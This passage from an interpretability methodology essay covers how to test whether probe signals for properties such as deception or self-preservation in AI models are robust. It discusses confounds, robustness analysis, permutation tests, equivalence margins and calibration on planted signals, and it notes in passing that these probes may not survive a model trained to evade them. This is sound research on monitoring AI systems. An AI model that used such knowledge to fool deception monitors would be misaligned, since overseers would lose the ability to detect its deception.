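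| Choice | Published experiments | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Entropy for the QBM, average activations for the others | Both statistics above for every encoder |
| Encoders | One trained copy of each | QBM, RBM and autoencoder, each with 20 seeds, plus untrained copies |
| Split | Units 1 to 4 and units 5 to 8 | All 35 balanced splits, with the entropy of both halves |
| Threshold | 1.9657 throughout | Set for each encoder on separate calibration trajectories |
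| Direction | Higher means Type A for entropy | The same, fixed in advance for both statistics |
| Test data | Mostly the same grid | New agents and new arrangements of the grid |

The researcher should report the whole distribution of AUCs over splits and seeds, including any near 0. Training 60 encoders would take two to five hours, since Altman gives a running time of two to five minutes per experiment on an ordinary processor. Once an encoder is trained, trying all 35 splits only requires regrouping existing numbers.

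The most important addition is a baseline on the raw features. For each trajectory, the researcher averages the seven features over time and trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the agent's type. A slightly stronger version uses the frequencies of the 128 binarised patterns. Both need labels, which the encoders don't, so the researcher also reports the AUC of each average feature by itself. One feature is reward, which Type B agents maximise and Type A agents don't, so average reward might separate the two groups without any encoder.

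If the raw features also reach an AUC of 1.0, the grid is too easy to show whether the encoder adds anything. The researcher could then match Type A and Type B trajectories on average reward, time on safe squares and time alive, and test the encoders on the matched set. Another set should contain agents with different objectives but identical policies, for instance because the only reward is on the safest square. Every method that uses only trajectories should have an AUC of about 0.5 on this set, and a higher score would point to an error in the experiment, such as labels leaking into the records.

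## How should a mixture of passes and failures be read?

Even a genuine signal will often fail at least one test. If it has a 0.9 chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. A researcher who requires a signal to pass every test will therefore reject many good signals, and may still accept a bad one if all the tests miss the same flaw. Looking at which tests the signal passed is more useful.

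In the table, a pass under "partitions" means the signal survived the harder data splits and, for a structural statistic, a sweep over unit partitions. A pass under "intervention" means changing the signal changed the model's behaviour by more than the controls did. A pass under "encoding" means the signal reappeared in other models or encoders.

| Partitions | Intervention | Encoding | Best-supported reading | Rival reading | Next experiment |
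|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Several models use the property | They share a confound that no split has separated from it | Vary the property and the suspected confound independently |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | One model uses the property and the others don't | The map or the new encoder lost the signal | Train a new probe in the second model |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Many models contain the information but don't use it | Backup copies hid the effect | Erase all the copies together |
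| Pass | Fail | Fail | One model contains the information but doesn't use it | Both failed tests were too weak | Run both tests on a planted signal |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Several models use a confound | The harder split left too little training data | Change only the confound and watch the behaviour |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The edit works through something other than the property | One model uses a narrow version of the property | Look for units that only the edit switches on |
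| Fail | Fail | Pass | Many models contain a confound from the inputs | The probe's training data were too narrow | Train on more varied data and repeat the split |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Nothing supports the signal | None of the tests could have detected it | Run all three tests on a planted signal |

If nobody has run a test, its cell should stay blank. Altman's self-preservation signal, for example, has no clear result on the encoding test, because he computed entropy for one encoder and average activations for the others.

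### Three patterns in more detail

A signal that fails only the intervention test is probably readable but unused. The depth directions in the bracket-matching transformers of Sharma and colleagues seemed to be an example, until further interventions suggested that the models do use them. One failed removal test is rarely enough to conclude that a signal is unused.

If a signal fails only the encoding test, this suggests that the model uses it but other models work differently. Suppose two networks always add three numbers correctly. The first computes a + b and then adds c, while the second computes b + c and then adds a. In the first network, a probe can read a + b, and changing that value changes the answer. In the second, the middle layer holds only a and b + c, which don't determine a + b. The failure in the second network refutes the claim that every network that adds three numbers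 computes a + b, but not the claim that the first one does.

A shared confound is harder to recognise. In the earlier example, a deception probe works in several language models because they all learned from text in which liars sound nervous. If the models treat nervous speakers as liars, changing their activations along the probe's direction will also change whom they judge to be lying, so the signal passes the intervention test. It fails only when somebody tests it on calm liars and nervous honest speakers. Until then, its three passes look the same as those of a signal that tracks deception, and testing one more model trained on similar text would only add another pass.

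### When agreement adds evidence

Philosophers of science have studied this problem under the name of robustness analysis. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes it as a procedure with four steps: study a result with several independent methods, find what stays the same, work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain any failures. If m methods each go wrong with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that all of them go wrong is

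p × p × … × p = pᵐ

If three methods are each wrong a fifth of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.008. But if all three rest on the same assumption, and its failure causes all their errors, the probability is 0.2.

Wimsatt illustrates the second case with models of group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms rather than between individuals. Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Nearly all the existing mathematical models predicted that group selection would rarely matter, so Wade examined twelve of them. The models had different authors, some of them sympathetic to group selection, and mostly different simplifications. But they shared assumptions from a set of five, all unrealistic and each biased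 against group selection. Every model included at least three of the five, and five models included them all. Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement illusory robustness.

Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that using methods based on different materials or theories isn't enough to justify a robustness argument, because the methods can still give statistically dependent evidence. For example, two language models with different architectures and developers may have learned the same association between lying and nervousness.

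But full independence seems too much to require. Schupbach points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that even the classic cases lack it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same motion in pollen of other shapes and in powdered minerals. These experiments had almost everything in common, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. Yet each ruled out a particular explanation. The other pollens ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. After decades of such experiments, the physicist Jean Perrin could argue that the motion had to come from the fluid.

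Schupbach concludes that a new test counts if it can discriminate between the favoured explanation and a rival that earlier tests didn't rule out. The favoured explanation should strongly predict that the result will appear again, and the rival should strongly predict that it won't. How different the test looks doesn't matter. Suppose a probe seems to detect deception but may be detecting nervousness. Moving it from a transformer to a state-space model is a big change, but if both models learned from the same text, the two explanations predict success equally strongly. Rewriting the test passages so that the liars sound calm is a small change, but only the deception explanation predicts that the probe will still work.

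The gain depends on how credible the rival was. If a test eliminates the rival completely, and every other explanation predicted the pass, then

P(favoured, after) = P(favoured, before) / (1 − P(rival, before))

Ruling out a rival explanation raises the probability of the favoured one from 0.5 to 0.83 if the rival had a probability of 0.4, but only to 0.56 if the rival had 0.1. The combined probability of explanations that nobody has thought of rises in the same proportion, from 0.1 to 0.17 in the first case.

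A probe could respond partly to deception and partly to nervousness. On Schupbach's account, explanations that could both be true still compete if either would be enough to explain the earlier results. A mixed signal produces a partial failure, such as an AUC that drops from 0.9 to 0.7 on calm liars. A researcher can then say that nervousness is a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

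Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Perrin's but disputes Schupbach's claim that it works equally well for agreement among theoretical models. If two models of an epidemic both predict that a measure will end it, the measure's real effectiveness can't by itself explain their agreement. The explanation must add that the models are adequate for detecting whether the measure works, just as a reading on a scale reflects someone's weight only if the scale works. Similarly, agreement among five encoders fitted to an agent's recorded behaviour is evidence about the agent only if there is reason to think that the encoders respond to the property when an agent has it.

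### Putting numbers on a pass

Most tests don't eliminate a rival completely, so it helps to work with odds. Let "real" mean that the signal tracks the property and "confounded" mean that it tracks something else. Bayes's rule says that a pass changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | real) / P(pass | confounded)

Suppose a real signal passes a new random split of the data with probability 0.9 and a confounded one with probability 0.8. One pass multiplies the odds that the signal is real by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and three independent passes multiply them by 1.125³ = 1.42. If confounded signals pass a grouped split with probability only 0.2, while real ones still pass with probability 0.9, a single pass multiplies the odds by 4.5. Starting from even odds, passing the three random splits raises the probability that the signal is real to 59%, and passing the one grouped split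 raises it to 82%. It would take passes on 13 independent random splits to raise the probability as much as one pass on the grouped split.

Even 1.42 is too high, because repeated random splits reuse the same examples, so a confound that survives one split will probably survive the next. If the three results always agreed, three passes would provide no more evidence than one.

The same rule applies to failures. Failing the random split multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and failing the grouped split multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A signal that passes three random splits but fails the grouped one ends up with odds of 1.42 × 0.125 = 0.18, or a probability of 15%.

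One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, so a researcher who invents a value such as 0.2 could get almost any answer. Harris makes a related point about Schupbach's conditions, which guarantee that the favoured explanation becomes more probable, though the increase may be negligible or substantial.

A rough estimate is often enough to choose between tests, though. In this example, passing the grouped split is stronger evidence than passing three random ones if confounded signals pass the grouped split less than 63% of the time, because 0.9/0.63 is about 1.42. A researcher may be confident that the rate is below 63% without knowing whether it is 10% or 40%.

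A researcher can also estimate the probability that a confound passes the test by building, say, 20 datasets with a known confound and no real signal, training a probe on each, and counting how many pass. If 4 pass, the estimate is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.44. If real signals pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the signal is real by something between 2 and 16. That range is wide, but all of it lies above 1.42. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the invented confounds resemble natural ones, so I would trust it more for ranking tests than for calculating a final probability.

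### Searching through 5,600 analyses

Suppose a researcher fits five encoders, each with eight hidden units, to each of a model's 32 layers, and tests all 35 ways of splitting an encoder's units into two groups of four. That makes 35 × 32 × 5 = 5,600 analyses. If there is no signal anywhere and each analysis has a 5% false-positive rate, about 280 will look significant.

Even if every result is due to chance, the best one will also look impressive. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.058 under chance. The highest of 5,600 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which here is an AUC of 0.71. Analyses of one dataset are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, though it is hard to say by how much.

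A permutation test on the maximum solves this problem without needing to know the correlations:

1. Compute all 5,600 AUCs and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the labels once, use the same shuffled labels in every analysis, and keep the highest of the 5,600 new AUCs.
3. Repeat the second step K times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles whose maximum is at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

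If 12 of 999 shuffles produce a maximum at least as large as the real one, then p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Using the same shuffle in every analysis preserves the correlations between analyses, so the shuffled maximum is inflated as much as the real one would be if there were no signal. For each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat any step that used the labels, such as training a probe or choosing a layer.

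Gröger and colleagues correct for depth in the same way. They also tried correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest corrected score, but that score still rose with the number of layers, so the correction has to account for picking the highest score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses their permutation test for all its measures of similarity.

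The older Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of analyses, which gives 0.0000089. It is valid but usually too strict, because it does not account for the correlations. It also needs far more shuffles. The smallest p-value that K shuffles can produce is 1/(K + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold would take about 112,000 shuffles, while the test on the maximum can reach 5% with 19.

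Shuffling is valid only if the shuffled units are exchangeable. When each agent supplies many trajectories, all of an agent's trajectories have to keep the same label. With three agents of each type, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p cannot fall below 0.05, however many trajectories each agent supplies.

### The best, the worst and the whole distribution

A significant maximum supports the claim that at least one of the 5,600 analyses contains a signal, which is much weaker than the claim that the signal is robust. The worst result is also a poor measure of robustness, because it can be low by chance. If the true AUC is 0.75 in every analysis and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of the 5,600 estimates will be around 0.57, and a critic could make a stable signal look useless by publishing that number alone.

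Reporting all the specifications avoids both kinds of selection. The researcher plots the 5,600 results in order, marks the published one, and breaks them down by encoder, layer and partition. The median for each encoder will show whether nearly all the low values come from one encoder, which a single overall average could hide.

The share of analyses that pass isn't the probability that the signal is real. All 5,600 analyses may use the same examples and so have the same confounds. The share also depends on which analyses the researcher included, since adding a hundred near-copies of a successful one would raise it. This is another reason to fix the list of analyses in advance.

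### When no effect means no effect

Several readings in the outcome table depend on there being no effect, such as an intervention that doesn't change behaviour. A result that isn't statistically significant can't establish that by itself, because a small experiment can miss a real effect.

To claim that a model doesn't use a signal, the researcher first sets an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 3 percentage points of accuracy, the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect must lie between −3 and +3 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because there are two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against each end of the range.

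This takes more data than people expect. If accuracy is about 80% and the researcher tests 200 questions with the intervention and 200 different ones without it, the standard error of the difference is 4 points and the interval extends 6.6 points either way. That interval cannot fit inside the margin, even if the two accuracies are identical. If the true effect is zero, the researcher needs about 3,050 questions in each condition for an 80% chance that the interval fits. If the researcher asks the same questions in both conditions, and the intervention changes whether the answer is right on only 4% of them, about 380 questions are enough.

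If the interval excludes zero, that is evidence of an effect. If it lies within the margin, that is evidence that any effect is too small to matter. Both can be true, as when a very large experiment gives an interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points and the effect is real but negligible. If neither is true, the table should have a question mark instead of "fail".

### Calibrating the test

An experiment with plenty of data can still fail because of the method. The last of Wimsatt's four steps is to explain failures, and he notes that a disagreement between methods can be a reason to recalibrate one of them. Schupbach mentions a case in which the failure did count against the result. Early electron micrographs showed a bag-shaped structure in bacteria, called the mesosome, but only when the sample was prepared in certain ways. Scientists eventually concluded that the preparation was creating it. In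 principle, the other preparations could have been destroying a real structure. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know how each method behaves when the answer isn't in doubt.

Researchers can build neural networks in which they know whether a signal is present. They can plant a signal, for instance by training a network on a task that it can solve only by using a particular variable. If an intervention fails to affect that network, something is wrong with the intervention. Researchers can also test for a signal that they know is absent, and a test that finds it anyway is too lenient.

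The strength of a failure as evidence depends on the test's calibration. Suppose a test detects planted signals 95% of the time and gives false positives 5% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the signal is present by 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. If the test detects only 30% of planted signals, with the same false positive rate, the factor is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so a failure is only weak evidence against the signal.

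The planted signal must be about as strong as the real one, or the calibration will overstate how sensitive the test is. Gröger and colleagues checked their method on artificial representations, some unrelated and some sharing a component of adjustable strength. The false positive rate was at most 5%, and the detection rate rose quickly as the shared component got stronger. When that component was weak, however, the corrected score was zero. A score of zero therefore means that the similarity is either absent or too weak for the method to detect.

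To test whether a signal comes from training, researchers usually compare the trained network with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a comparison between BERT and 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer of the trained network, but their advantage over probes on the random copies was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, the advantage was significant only in the middle layers. The sentiment result is not evidence that training made no difference, and the trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

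Other absent cases can be used to test other claims. Reinitialising one block of a network shows whether the signal depends on what that block learned. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserves everything a linear probe could read but scrambles the individual units, so it is a good control for claims about particular units or about how to divide them. Many of these controls take little compute. A rotation, for example, needs no retraining, and 20 random copies can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

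Calibration can't settle every ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation errors, which more data and seeds reduce, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit all the results equally well. If two pathways can each produce the behaviour, repeating the same ablation will not show how much each contributes. A different intervention, such as removing both pathways together, might. If the evidence doesn't rule out all but one explanation, the paper recommends reporting all those that fit.

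### An order of testing

It makes sense to run tests that reuse saved activations first and tests that train new models last. The thresholds below are examples, but a researcher should write down a set of thresholds, and the direction that counts as a pass, before looking at the results.

| Stage | Work required | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, and baselines that use only text or raw records | Small classifiers on saved data | AUC at least 0.05 above the best baseline |
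| Harder data splits and a sweep over unit partitions | Refitting probes and regrouping saved values | Median AUC of at least 0.75 |
| Untrained copies of the network | Forward passes through 20 or more copies | Higher than every copy |
| Interventions, first on a planted signal and then on the real one | Many runs of the model | Detects 80% of planted signals, then changes accuracy by 5 points more than matched random edits |
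| New seeds, encoders and models | Training encoders and fitting maps | Keeps 70% of the above-chance AUC |
| New training data | Training models from scratch | Keeps 70% of the above-chance AUC on data without the suspected confound |

The choice of which test to run next depends on what the test could rule out as well as how long it takes. With the probabilities used earlier, a grouped split is a better use of time than additional random splits unless it takes over 13 times as long as one of them. A test can wait, however quick it is, if the signal would pass it under every remaining rival explanation.

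A failure at an early stage is a reason to stop only if the test would have detected a planted signal of similar strength. In that case, there is little point in training new models to see whether the confound appears in them too. Otherwise, the researcher should repair the test, rerun it on examples set aside at the start, and report both attempts. All of these tests concern accidental variation, so passing them doesn't imply that a signal would survive in a model trained against the probe.
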